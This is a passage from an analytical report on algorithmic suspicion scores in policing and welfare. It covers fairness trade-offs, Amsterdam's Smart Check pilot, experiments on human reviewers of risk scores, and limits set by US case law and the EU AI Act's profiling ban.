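The two-group example shows how this could happen. Suppose an agency stops flagging 100 members of A who each have a 3% chance of a recorded offence, and instead flags 100 members of B who each have a 2% chance. The true risks are 10% for A's members and about 13% for B's, so the agency will flag about 13 offenders instead of 10. But the records will show two offenders instead of three, so making the flags fairer will seem to make them less accurate. If the agency went further and replaced the same members of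 A with members of B who have a 1% chance of a recorded offence, it would flag fewer offenders, because their true risk is about 7%.

Whether a correction helps or goes too far therefore depends on how much more of one group's offending the police detect. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge that a correction could overshoot and that there are no reliable data on who commits crimes. As their clearest evidence of biased arrests, they cite survey estimates that Black people make up 12.5% of illegal drug users in the United States but 29% of drug arrests.

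The estimates by Corbett-Davies and colleagues concern violent crime, where the evidence is less direct. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite research that did not support higher rates of violence among Black people after adjusting for poverty, neighbourhood crime and other conditions. Such adjustments can help show that race does not cause violence, but they do not establish that the groups' overall rates, which determine the trade-off, are equal.

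Their own experiment does not measure the trade-off well either. They adjusted a model until it rated Black people and others as low-risk at nearly the same rate, and wrong high-risk ratings almost disappeared, but only because the model flagged hardly anyone. In a sample of 1,244 people, described in their appendix, the ordinary model rated 300 as high-risk and the adjusted model rated only 23. The adjusted model missed 421 of the 441 people recorded as reoffending, compared with 231 for the ordinary model. Releasing more people may be a good policy, but Corbett-Davies and colleagues isolated the effect of equality by keeping the number of detentions fixed. A second adjusted model, designed to equalise error rates, also flagged far fewer people than the model it replaced (219 instead of 431).

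Cofone and Khern-am-nuai have stronger evidence that ordinary modelling can widen a gap between groups. In the original COMPAS ratings, Black people were 2.07 times as likely as White people to be rated high-risk. When the researchers trained a standard model on those ratings, the ratio rose to 2.66. Converting probabilities into yes-or-no labels can have this effect. If 60% of people with one profile and 40% of people with another were rated high-risk, a model that labels everyone by the more likely outcome would rate all of the first group high-risk and none of the second. Using the probabilities directly would avoid that particular exaggeration without reducing accuracy.

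Research on "model multiplicity" has found that several models can usually predict an outcome equally well. An agency may therefore be able to find a model that is just as accurate and less unequal. The impossibility theorem would still apply, but the agency should at least look for such a model before concluding that fairness would lead to more deaths.

### Amsterdam's first model

Amsterdam tested a correction on Smart Check, a score for welfare applications. The case is useful here because the city disclosed several versions of the model and measured its errors before and after the correction, which police forces rarely do. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the investigative newsroom designed tests that the city ran on its confidential data.

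The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening of applications from caseworkers and select those that needed investigation. An investigator could then demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors.

Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the designers chose 15 features for the model, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. They trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. Before anybody tested it for bias, they had already applied the first kind of correction by leaving out gender, nationality and age and trying to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

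The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Lighthouse Reports' comparison of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants shows how much a judgment of the model's fairness depends on the measure used.

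| Measure for the first model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures indicate bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last indicates bias against Dutch ones. The figures imply that officials considered about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones worth investigating. Because these base rates differed, the measures were bound to conflict. The city admitted that the officials' labels were open to subjective interpretation.

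Caseworkers had biases too, but in the other direction. They were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and women than men, while the first model was more likely to wrongly flag men.

### The reweighting and the pilot

The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It reweighted the training data by nationality. Among past cases that needed investigation, it gave more weight to those where the applicant had a Western nationality and less to the rest. It did the opposite for cases that needed no investigation.

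On the earlier applications, this almost eliminated the gap in wrong flags between Western and non-Western applicants. But the difference between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. A gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined, also grew substantially. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had similarly warned that treating migrants fairly overall would not guarantee fair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular areas.

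The city wrote in its Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. It then piloted the model on nearly 1,600 new applications in mid-2023. This time the errors had real consequences, although an employee checked each flag before an investigation began.

The bias had reversed, so the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than the old process at finding applications that needed one. The city gave a more favourable account on openresearch.amsterdam, describing the model as apparently better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis as inconclusive. In both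 accounts, the city could not show that the model treated people fairly.

The training sample probably explains part of the poor performance. More than half of its cases were labelled as needing investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. A model trained on so many such cases can easily overestimate risk in ordinary applications. Lighthouse Reports also thinks the city set the threshold for flagging too low. Raising it would have reduced the number of flags.

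The reversed bias is harder to explain. The 2023 applicants may have differed from earlier ones, and with so few cases some of the change could be due to chance. Employees also decided which flags were wrong, so any difference in how they judged Dutch and non-Dutch applications would have affected the measurement.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be sure of preventing unintended discrimination. The council agreed the following April. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Some of the team had wanted another year to improve the model.

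Stopping the pilot did not end the bias, because the city went back to the caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found unequal. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". His objection is fair, but it does not justify keeping a model that was no better at finding errors. Having measured the caseworkers' bias for the first time, the city should also have tried to correct it.

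### What changes when the score is for policing

One failed pilot does not prove that reweighting never works, but in several respects Amsterdam had an easier task than a police force would. Every applicant submitted a form, so the city knew exactly whom the model had assessed. It could reopen old applications to check a flag without affecting anyone. Police cannot search a car that passed a camera last year, and searching one today requires stopping the driver.

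Errors also have different consequences in welfare and policing. A welfare investigation can delay money a family needs, and Lighthouse Reports describes investigations as stressful and sometimes traumatising. A wrong police flag can lead to a roadside search or an arrest. Amsterdam's approach of spreading wrong flags evenly across groups may be easier to defend when an agency can also make each error less harmful.

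Police scores also have a stronger feedback loop. The city could compare the model with a separate set of past investigations. But if a police force reweights its records once and then uses the new score to decide where to send officers, what the officers find will start to skew the records again. The force would have to keep recalculating the weights.

### Random checks and Amnesty's objections

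Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) calls for a ban on risk profiling in law enforcement, migration and social security, and rejects the idea that better statistics can make such scores acceptable. Amnesty argues that technical fixes and more data can never completely remove bias, because the bias comes from the society and institutions that produce the data. It considers mathematical fairness measures a limited tool and objects to relying on statistics to prove that a system does not discriminate.

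The COMPAS and Amsterdam cases support part of this. An agency can choose the measure on which its score looks best, and equalising one measure can make another worse. But a correction may be worth using even though it cannot remove all bias. Officers' decisions are biased too, and in New York, police using a score could have found most of the weapons while stopping fewer Black people. A score should be compared with what the agency would do without it, which might be to rely on officers' judgment or to make far fewer stops.

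Amnesty also calls it a mistake to use random samples as ground truth, the facts designers use to build and check a model. This is its most important technical objection, because random checks are the best answer to biased records. If an agency chooses whom to check at random, differences in past policing cannot affect who enters the data. With enough checks, the agency could estimate each group's true base rate and how many offenders a score misses, which it cannot do from ordinary stop records.

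Random selection does not make the checks themselves objective. In Amsterdam, officials could have drawn applications by lottery and still judged the same mistake more harshly when a migrant made it. Amnesty's broader argument that institutions shape their data applies fully to such judgements. It applies much less to searches for drugs or weapons if officers search everyone in the sample equally thoroughly, because they either find something or do not. Random samples therefore provide much better labels for contraband than for suspicious behaviour or "investigation worthiness".

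For rare crimes, the bigger problem is the number of random checks needed. Amsterdam's Participation Council, a committee that included benefit recipients, put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3%. At that rate, 3,400 random checks would find about 100 cases. On the imagined road where 100 in a million drivers carry contraband, 10,000 random searches would find about one. To find 100, an agency would have to search all million cars, including those of 999,900 innocent drivers, the people the correction is meant to treat more fairly. Police could not lawfully collect such a sample where they need specific grounds for each stop.

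Random checks are more practical where an agency already inspects everyone or nearly everyone. Until 2007, Amsterdam visited the home of every welfare applicant, so a record of those visits would have been free of the selection that distorted the city's later training data. But getting unbiased data this way meant intruding on every applicant.

Amnesty also objects that risk profiling judges people by their resemblance to past offenders, even if they have done nothing that indicates a crime. No change to the data would resolve this objection, because even if more accurate labels made the resemblance a better predictor, the agency would still be acting on what other people did.

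The other objection is to the choice of target. Amnesty argues that even flawless data will produce discriminatory results if a system's purpose is to scrutinise people who are already marginalised. A random sample of welfare applicants can show how many of them make errors, but it can't justify looking for errors in that group. De Zwart asked why Amsterdam did not instead build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had never applied.

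## Experiments on whether human review catches biased scores

Agencies that use scores often rely on human reviewers to catch the errors that remain after statistical correction. In experiments, people usually predict better with a score than without one, but they rarely recognise when it is wrong, and some use it in ways that disadvantage Black people. In one large experiment, asking reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the score reduced that disadvantage but did not help them judge how accurate the score was.

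### What a reviewer has to do

A reviewer can correct a wrong flag only if they notice that it may be wrong, have information that the model did not use, and are free to overrule it. A roadside officer who has only a tip from the Border Patrol lacks that information. The ICE officer who did not know what data had produced a lead had little chance of noticing an error in it. An analyst with a complete file may still not be free to overrule a flag if managers expect every high score to lead to a stop.

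Even excellent review leaves many wrong flags when a crime is rare. On the imagined road where 100 of a million drivers carry contraband, the software produced 90 correct flags and 9,999 wrong ones. Suppose a reviewer clears 90% of the wrong flags and only 10% of the correct ones. That leaves 81 carriers and about 1,000 innocent drivers still flagged, so only 7.5% of the remaining flags are correct.

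Real reviewers fall short of this in two main ways. One is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine too readily, even when other evidence contradicts it. The other is selective adherence, in which reviewers follow the machine when its output matches their own view, which may be a stereotype, and overrule it when it does not.

Selective adherence can make a score's results less fair while reducing its errors. Suppose a score flags 100 innocent people in each of two groups, A and B. A reviewer who thinks of group A as more criminal clears 20 of them in A and 50 in B. The review removes 70 errors, but 80 innocent people in A and 50 in B still face a stop.

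### How people use risk scores for Black and White defendants

Some of the most detailed experiments used members of the public in place of judges. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 people recruited online to estimate how likely criminal defendants were to be arrested or miss a court date if released before trial. Each participant judged 25 real defendants whose outcomes the researchers knew. A randomly chosen group also saw a risk score, which a model had calculated from the defendant's age, type of offence and record of arrests, convictions and missed court dates.

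The score helped people, but they still did worse than the score alone. With a prediction of 50% as the threshold for high risk, the false positive rate was 17.7% for people without the score, 14.8% for people with it, and 10.1% for the score alone.

Green and Chen also measured the score's influence on people's estimates, from 0 if people ignored the score to 1 if they adopted it. When the score was higher than people's unaided estimate, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for White ones. For example, people who would have guessed 30% unaided and saw a score of 40% would guess about 37% for a Black defendant and 35% for a White one. When the score was lower than the unaided estimate, its influence was about 0.6 for both groups.

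Scores above the unaided estimate raised predictions slightly more for Black defendants (7.5 percentage points on average) than for White defendants (6.3 points). This gap was not statistically significant when the researchers averaged the predictions for each defendant, but a similar gap was significant when they counted each prediction separately.

Participants also went above the score more often for Black defendants (30% of predictions) than for White defendants (22%). The analysis linked departures from the score to age, type of offence and criminal record, and found no separate effect of race. Participants seem to have raised their estimates when they saw a long record, although the score already included it. Because Black defendants had more previous arrests and convictions on average, this double counting raised the estimates for them more. An officer who believes no racial stereotype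 could make the same mistake by treating a driver's old arrests as a further reason to trust a score that already includes them.

Participants could not judge their own accuracy or the score's. The more confident they were, the worse they predicted, and their ratings of the score's accuracy were not significantly related to its accuracy on the cases they had seen.

However, the experiment gave human review little chance to succeed. Participants saw the five facts that the model used, plus the defendant's race and gender, so they had almost no useful information that the model lacked. A reviewer with more information might do better. In Chicago's READI programme, for example, outreach workers picked men who benefited more than those selected by the model alone. Experiments have also produced conflicting results on race. *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020) notes that Dressel and Farid, who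 also used online participants, did not find that race influenced people's judgements.

A score can also change what people do with the same estimate of risk. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) reports an experiment with 2,140 lay participants that separated predicting risk from deciding how to act on it. Seeing a score improved participants' predictions, but it also made their decisions to detain more sensitive to increases in perceived risk, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. Police reviewers could likewise estimate a driver's risk more accurately but give less thought to whether that risk justifies a stop.

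### Officials and police officers

Professionals do not always defer to software. In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave 124 Dutch police officers three scenarios involving a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each, the officers had to help close off the area, and a mock AI system recommended one of two locations based on the offender's predicted escape route. The officers were more likely to trust and follow a recommendation that matched their professional intuition than one that contradicted it.

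This is evidence against automation bias, but it does not show that officers catch errors. An officer who rejects whatever contradicts their intuition will overrule good advice as well as bad. The task also did not involve any suspect's race or other group membership, so it could not show whether stereotypes shaped the officers' choices.

An earlier Dutch experiment by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, which Selten and colleagues discuss, did test the effect of stereotypes. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than a human expert's. But they were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance, from either source, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The researchers did not find this pattern when they repeated the experiment with Dutch civil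 servants. They suggested that officials had become more alert to bias after a recent scandal over childcare benefits, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist discriminatory recommendations by asking human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. The staff followed a discriminatory system as often as one designed to be fair. A police agency therefore cannot assume that human reviewers will correct bias left in a scoring system.

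Reviewers may even restore a bias that designers have removed. In a preliminary draft, *Mislearning from Selected Crime Data*, González, De Martini and colleagues (2026) tested 182 captains in Colombia's national police. The captains saw the number of reported crimes in two fictional neighbourhoods and the share of crimes that residents reported, then judged which neighbourhood had more crime. For example, a neighbourhood with 30 reports and a reporting rate of 19% had about 158 crimes, more than the 150 in a neighbourhood with 60 reports and a rate of 40%.

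The captains chose correctly 77% of the time when the raw reports pointed to the right answer, but only 41% of the time when they had to adjust for reporting. The researchers then gave some captains recommendations from an algorithm that made this adjustment and others recommendations based on raw reports, and told them which kind they had. The adjusted recommendations did not improve accuracy overall in the cases where adjustment mattered. In those cases, captains who had previously made the most errors overrode the adjusted algorithm 69% of the time and the unadjusted one only 18% of the time.

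When an agency corrects its score for uneven policing, officers who treat recorded crime as actual crime may see the correction as a mistake and overrule it. In the experiment, captains who knew more about the biases in crime reports made far fewer of these errors, which suggests that reviewers need to understand how police records are made. The experiment did not test whether training would give them that understanding, and it concerned neighbourhoods rather than individual people.

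### Whether explanations help

In the Dutch police experiment, some recommendations came with a short, everyday explanation of why the system recommended one location over the other. These explanations had no effect on officers' trust.

*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested text, visual and combined explanations of predictive policing advice on retired police officers and lay people. The combined version increased the officers' stated trust but did not improve decisions. No version helped people trust the system when it was right and distrust it when it was wrong.

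In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen tested an explanation that listed which facts raised or lowered a defendant's score, hoping it would discourage people from counting those facts twice. The explanation did not make predictions more accurate than showing the score alone, and participants still departed from the score in ways that were harsher on Black defendants.

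### Judges who could depart from the score

Courts provide evidence from real decisions. In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Green and Chen report that the score recommended immediate release without a financial condition for 90% of defendants. The share judges actually released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, before falling back towards its earlier level. Judges must therefore have rejected at least 55 of every 90 such recommendations.

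Kentucky's judges clearly felt free to overrule the score, but studies disagree about whether it affected racial disparities. The analysis behind these figures found no change, while Alex Albright's study of Kentucky found an increase. Green and Chen cite several studies with similar findings and attribute the increase partly to judges who treated Black defendants more harshly than similar White ones. In Broward County, Florida, judges penalised Black defendants more than White defendants for moving into a higher risk category.

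Judges can also respond differently to a risk assessment depending on whether the defendant is poor or rich. In one experiment, 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk assessment made them more likely to imprison a defendant of low socioeconomic status and less likely to imprison one of high status.

Green and Chen also cite evidence that experts can override some wrong predictions in practice. But a judge has a case file and can hear from both sides, while an officer at the roadside may have a few minutes and a one-line alert. Officers may also have an incentive to act on a flag, because releasing a driver who turns out to be a smuggler could bring blame, whereas a fruitless search rarely leads to a lawsuit like Alek Schott's.

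### How reliance on review can backfire

Ben Green, who ran the American experiments with Yiling Chen, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that oversight rules can legitimise flawed tools. Laws and official policies often permit a score on condition that a person makes the final decision. If people cannot provide the protection expected of them, the rule makes a tool look safe without fixing it, and lets agencies and vendors blame its errors on the employee who reviewed the score. Before agencies use a tool, Green wants them to show that it is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works. Amnesty International also calls a human in the loop an insufficient safeguard.

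Green's argument is strongest where officials would have rejected a tool if they had not been promised human review. It does not imply that agencies should remove human reviewers, who can sometimes learn things that no database contains. For example, a pamphlet from a whiskey museum supported Grace Knowles's account of her trip.

The legal scholar Elizabeth Joh warns that automation may also weaken the skill officers need to review scores. In *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police*, she compares police officers to metalworkers who become machine operators and gradually lose their knowledge of the craft. If software chooses whom to suspect, officers get less practice at telling suspicious behaviour from innocent behaviour, and may become less able to recognise when the software has flagged the wrong person.

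Joh predicts this effect but does not measure it. The Colombian experiment provides weak evidence that practice matters. Captains whose last job involved planning patrols were 20 percentage points more likely than administrative officers to look at reporting rates when they had the choice, although other differences between the two groups could explain this. New York's weapon stops suggest that officers had less skill to lose than courts often assume. But those officers improved when they became more selective, and officers who only act on flags would have less opportunity to improve in this way.

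Automation can also change work in ways its designers did not expect. Joh (2022), in *The Unexpected Consequences of Automation in Policing*, describes how early autopilots gave pilots new tasks, some of which they misunderstood or ignored. She also cites a 2021 report in which Chicago's inspector general found that police changed their behaviour after the city installed a gunshot detection system. An agency that tests a score only before officers start using it would miss such changes.

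### Designs for better review

Reviewers might do better if they recorded a judgement before seeing the score, had to cite facts independent of the score, and knew that the agency tracked their overrides by group. Green and Chen tested the first of these proposals. In their pretrial release experiment, 1,156 online participants each judged 40 defendants under one of six arrangements. In one arrangement, participants made a prediction, saw the score and could then change their answer.

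| Measure | Score shown from the start | Own judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the accuracy gap between unaided people and the score that participants closed | 46% | 60% |
| Extra influence of a higher score on predictions about Black defendants | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Racial gap in departures from the score | 2.3 percentage points | 0.6 percentage points |

The two figures that show a large fall in the score's extra influence are not fully comparable. For people who judged first, the researchers measured influence relative to each person's own initial estimate, so the measure excluded any racial bias in that estimate. The gap in departures from the score is a better comparison because the researchers calculated it the same way for both arrangements. It also fell by about three-quarters.

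Judging each case before seeing the score also seems to have trained people, because their initial estimates were more accurate than those of participants who never saw a score. Telling people the outcome after every case led many to start answering 0% or 100%, and their accuracy fell to about the level of people without a score. Police officers receive similar feedback, since a search either finds something or does not.

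The judge-first design needs some adaptation for policing, because an officer whom the Border Patrol asks to stop a car already knows that someone finds it suspicious. An agency could instead give its analysts a mix of flagged and unflagged files and reveal each score only after they had recorded a judgement. This would also let them notice some people the software had missed.

Another option is to show a score only when it is likely to help. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) describes an experiment with software that displayed its risk score only when it predicted that the score would be more accurate than the participant's own estimate. Such software needs past cases with known outcomes, and police don't know the outcomes for most people they never stopped.

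Requiring officers to cite facts independent of a score would make them justify following it. Some courts do the reverse, treating the score as the default and asking judges to justify departing from it. The requirement would work only if the facts had to be specific. New York's officers also had to give reasons for their stops, but they could simply tick a box for "furtive movements". Officers would also need to know what went into the score. Otherwise, they might cite a rental car or an old arrest as independent evidence when the model had already counted it.

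Tracking overrides could expose selective adherence, though it would not itself correct a decision. Suppose software flags 1,000 drivers in each of two groups. Reviewers clear 400 in group A and 600 in group B, and police search the rest. They find contraband on 30 of the 600 drivers searched in A (5%) and 40 of the 400 in B (10%). Reviewers upheld more flags in A, and a smaller share of those flags proved right, so reviewers seem to accept weaker evidence against A's members.

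The same figures could arise if the software's flags were less accurate for group A and reviewers failed to notice. To separate the two explanations, the agency could add paired files, like those used to test AI models, to the reviewers' ordinary work and give the two versions to different reviewers. If reviewers cleared one version more often, the difference would come from them, not the score.

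## Laws and court rulings that limit suspicion scores

The U.S. Supreme Court has never decided whether a suspicion score can justify a stop by itself. Since February 2025, the European Union has banned AI systems that rely solely on a profile to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Both legal systems let police use a score alongside other evidence, so most disputes are about how much other evidence police need and whether anyone outside the police can check the score.

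### Whether a score can justify a stop by itself

In *Machine Learning, Automated Suspicion Algorithms, and the Fourth Amendment*, Rich argues that a program's flag is not enough to establish reasonable suspicion. Reasonable suspicion depends on everything the officer knows, including facts that suggest innocence, while a program uses only the data it receives. For example, a program might flag a car for an odd route without any data about the surfboard on its roof, which could explain the trip. An officer may count the flag as one fact among several, but a person still has to judge the whole situation. Rich also finds existing doctrine inadequate for these programs and proposes ways outside the courts to ensure their accuracy.

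Simmons (2016) reaches the same conclusion in *Quantifying Criminal Procedure* about the algorithms of the time, which often generalised from broad categories instead of using a suspect's specific conduct. But Simmons argues that a better algorithm could qualify. It would have to exclude race and religion, avoid data shaped by past discrimination and include what the individual had done. Judges would need to understand how it worked. Courts would also have to set a percentage for reasonable suspicion, because an officer cannot compare a 12% prediction with a standard that has no number.

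Suppose courts let a flag alone justify a stop only if at least 20% of the system's flags were right. On the imagined road where 100 of a million drivers carry contraband, only 0.9% of flags are right, so a flag alone would never justify a stop. To reach 20%, the system would have to be about 2,500 times as likely to flag a carrier as an innocent driver, but it is only 90 times as likely. If 10,000 of the million drivers carried contraband, 47.6% of the same system's flags would be right, well above the threshold.

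A numerical threshold for suspicion would also expose weak judgement by officers. When New York's police stopped people on suspicion of having a weapon, they found one in 3% of stops, and even a 5% threshold would have ruled out most of those stops. Courts have declined to set a threshold, and the Supreme Court has called probable cause a fluid concept that does not reduce to neat legal rules.

Simmons expects algorithms to outperform officers, citing research in which mechanical predictions were on average 10% more accurate than people's judgements. New York's records support the claim better, because the 10% figure comes from a review in a psychology journal and does not measure police stops.

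Other scholars reject the idea however accurate the score is. If 80% of drivers who fit a certain pattern carry drugs, the prediction is just as strong for the 20% who do not, and it identifies nothing a particular driver did. Simmons starts from the view that officers and judges have always made predictions, relying on intuition because they had no better tools. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether an officer's inference from a nervous manner or a bulging pocket is more specific to the person than a program's.

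### What courts already accept from officers

In practice, courts sometimes accept very little evidence about the individual. *(Mis)judging Suspicion*, Keene's 2026 article in the *American Criminal Law Review*, describes the case of Otha Ray Flowers, who was sitting with another man in a parked car outside an open convenience store at 8:30 on a Saturday evening. An officer watched them for 10 to 15 seconds. At least five police vehicles then blocked the car in, and police found a gun.

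A federal appeals court upheld the stop in 2021. The majority described the men as "dawdling" and wrote that they had parked as far from the storefront as possible, which suggested they might be planning a robbery. The officer had not testified that the parking space was suspicious. Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod disagreed about the stop, pointing out that the small lot had only five or six available spaces and that the men could have been finishing a conversation or answering a text message.

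The majority also stressed that the area had a lot of crime. The Supreme Court had ruled in *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000) that police may consider this as context, although being in such an area is not enough by itself. Keene cites research finding that whether officers call an area "high-crime" is more closely related to its residents' race than to its crime rate. The label can therefore act as a proxy for race. Keene also argues that judges sometimes add their own stereotypes when the evidence is ambiguous.

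Keene suggests prohibiting the label "high-crime area" or, otherwise, requiring judges to acknowledge when behaviour is ambiguous and to question inferences that fit a stereotype. The article is about officers and judges, but scores would raise the same problem. A court that accepts the label without any figures has little reason to reject a software company's number for the same area, even if the number comes from biased arrest records.

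In *Reasonably Suspicious Algorithms*, Barrett expects predictions to weaken the standard in this way at the US border. Predictions resemble evidence that courts already accept, such as informants' tips, so judges may overlook their flaws. The factors that count toward suspicion are already elastic. Barrett cites a judge's complaint that courts had treated one car as suspicious for being dirty and muddy and another for being "squeaky-clean".

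A US ban on relying on one factor alone can still leave room for an ethnic stereotype. In *United States v. Brignoni-Ponce* (1975), the Supreme Court held that officers near the border could treat Mexican appearance as a relevant factor, though it could not justify a stop alone. The case concerned immigration status and does not support treating ethnicity as a sign of smuggling.

### Scores that avoid the US test

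Simmons explains that US courts do not generally treat gathering information from public sources as a search, so police can calculate scores for a million drivers without grounds to suspect any of them. Some justices have suggested that combining enough public information about a person could count as a search, but Simmons found in 2016 that courts had not widely accepted this theory.

At the border itself, officers may carry out routine searches without any suspicion. Barrett notes that the law requires suspicion only for especially intrusive searches, such as searches of a person's body. A biased score could therefore determine whose luggage officers open without a court asking whether the score established reasonable suspicion.

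Away from the border, police can avoid the same question by making a pretext stop. Even Alek Schott's successful lawsuit did not change the doctrine, because the jury did not rule on the algorithm.

### The EU ban on predictions from a profile

The EU's AI Act takes a more direct approach by regulating the software itself. European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, set out three conditions for the ban in Article 5(1)(d):

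- A company or agency sells an AI system, puts it into service for this purpose or uses it.
- The system assesses or predicts the risk that a person will commit a crime.
- The prediction rests solely on profiling the person, on assessing their personality traits and characteristics, or on both.

All three must apply. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's courts have the last word on what the article means.

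EU law defines profiling broadly, as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone's life, including their economic situation, behaviour, location or movements. Profiling also includes building a general profile from past offenders and applying it to an individual. The AI Act's examples of personal characteristics include nationality, place of residence, number of children, debt and type of car.

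The ban covers crimes that may already be under way as well as future ones. A program that predicted smuggling only from a driver's route and rental car, or only from the driver's spending, would therefore seem to meet its conditions.

The European Commission gives the example of a police force that predicts terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. It also considers a system likely to be illegal if it rates children as future offenders because a sibling or friend has a high score, leading police to register and monitor them. Chicago's pilot used personal links in much the same way, but its model predicted who would be murdered, and Article 5(1)(d) covers only predictions of who will commit a crime. A police force that treated predicted victims as suspects, as Chicago officers apparently did, might argue that its software fell outside the ban.

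### What "solely" leaves permitted

The article does not apply when an AI system supports a human assessment that a person is involved in crime, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The Commission gives the example of police investigating two men for a possible armed robbery after finding their conversations about buying weapons on the dark web. Officers may then use AI to combine the suspects' plate-reader records with predictions about places, because the conversations already give them grounds to suspect these two men in particular.

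If software picks out a stranger and an analyst then approves the flag, the approval does not meet the exception's requirement for earlier facts. The Border Patrol has an algorithm flag journeys "for human inspection", and that inspection alone would not qualify the practice for the exception.

Another of the Commission's examples is harder to reconcile with this order, because the software may flag a suspect before any person does. In this example, the Commission allows AI to classify dangerous behaviour in a crowd as a sign that someone is about to commit a crime, provided a person meaningfully reviews the result before anyone acts. The Commission reasons that the system responds to threatening conduct rather than personal traits.

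A company that sells travel-pattern software could use that reasoning to call an unusual route suspicious behaviour. The best reply is that the facts must be directly linked to a crime. A quick trip to the border is an objective fact that is easy to verify, but millions of people make such trips for lawful reasons. The guidelines do not specify how strong the link must be.

They do address attempts to evade the ban by adding a token piece of evidence. Any additional element must be "real, substantial and meaningful", which officials must judge case by case. A system that uses someone's nationality and address would presumably remain illegal if it also considered the weather, but probably not if it added a credible witness report.

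Several kinds of police software fall outside the article:

- It does not normally cover predictions about places. If a system uses the crime rate where someone lives to predict that person's offending, however, the Commission treats it as a prediction about a person.
- It covers criminal offences but not administrative ones, such as minor traffic violations.
- It generally excludes predictions about companies, and customs systems that assess goods using verifiable information about the shipment.
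- It applies only to AI, which under the Act generally excludes programs that just carry out rules written by people. A hand-built points list like Operation LASER's could escape for that reason.

Courts can also keep using tools like COMPAS. The guidelines allow a judge deciding on pre-trial detention to consult an AI tool that uses criminal history, age, social behaviour, income and employment, as long as the judge's decision rests on established grounds. The ban therefore permits many inputs that can act as proxies, but limits how much the decision can depend on them.

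EU law requires banks to look for money laundering. The ban does not apply to banks that use AI for this if they use the data specified in the anti-laundering rules and a person verifies the results. It also does not apply to banks that profile customers only to protect their own business, because they are not trying to predict a specific crime.

The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and authorities could enforce it from 2 August that year. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, written about a year after the Commission's guidelines, reported that no authority had announced any action under the Act's prohibitions. The lack of announced action could mean that agencies had stopped using forbidden systems, that they had never used many, or that nobody was checking for violations.

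### Duties on the systems that remain legal

The AI Act classifies police systems that predict individuals' offending as high-risk if they do not rely solely on a profile. Their developers and users will have duties for risk management, data quality, transparency and monitoring, and public bodies will have to assess the effect on fundamental rights. The people who oversee a system must have the training and authority to understand its limits, resist automation bias and stop using it when necessary. Experiments on human review suggest that such oversight will be difficult.

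These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The regulation cites delays in technical standards and national supervisory arrangements. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists law enforcement among the areas affected by the postponement.

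If a police force installs a system before December 2027 and does not significantly change its design, it has until 2 August 2030 to meet the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements. The ban in Article 5 and data protection law apply throughout. EU data protection rules for police already forbid profiling that results in direct or indirect discrimination.

The Omnibus also made bias easier to investigate. An auditor needs some data on ethnicity to compare error rates between ethnic groups, but EU law tightly restricts the use of such data. The Act originally made an exception for developers of high-risk systems to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus extended this exception to the agencies that use those systems, and to developers and users of other AI, where the data are strictly necessary and safeguards are in place.

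Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights gained a clearer procedure for obtaining a system's documentation. They can request it from the national authority that supervises AI, which must obtain it from the developer or user if necessary. The public will see less, because the Act puts law enforcement systems in a non-public section of its register. A driver who suspects that a score led to a stop may therefore depend on an official body to investigate.

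### The passenger-data ruling

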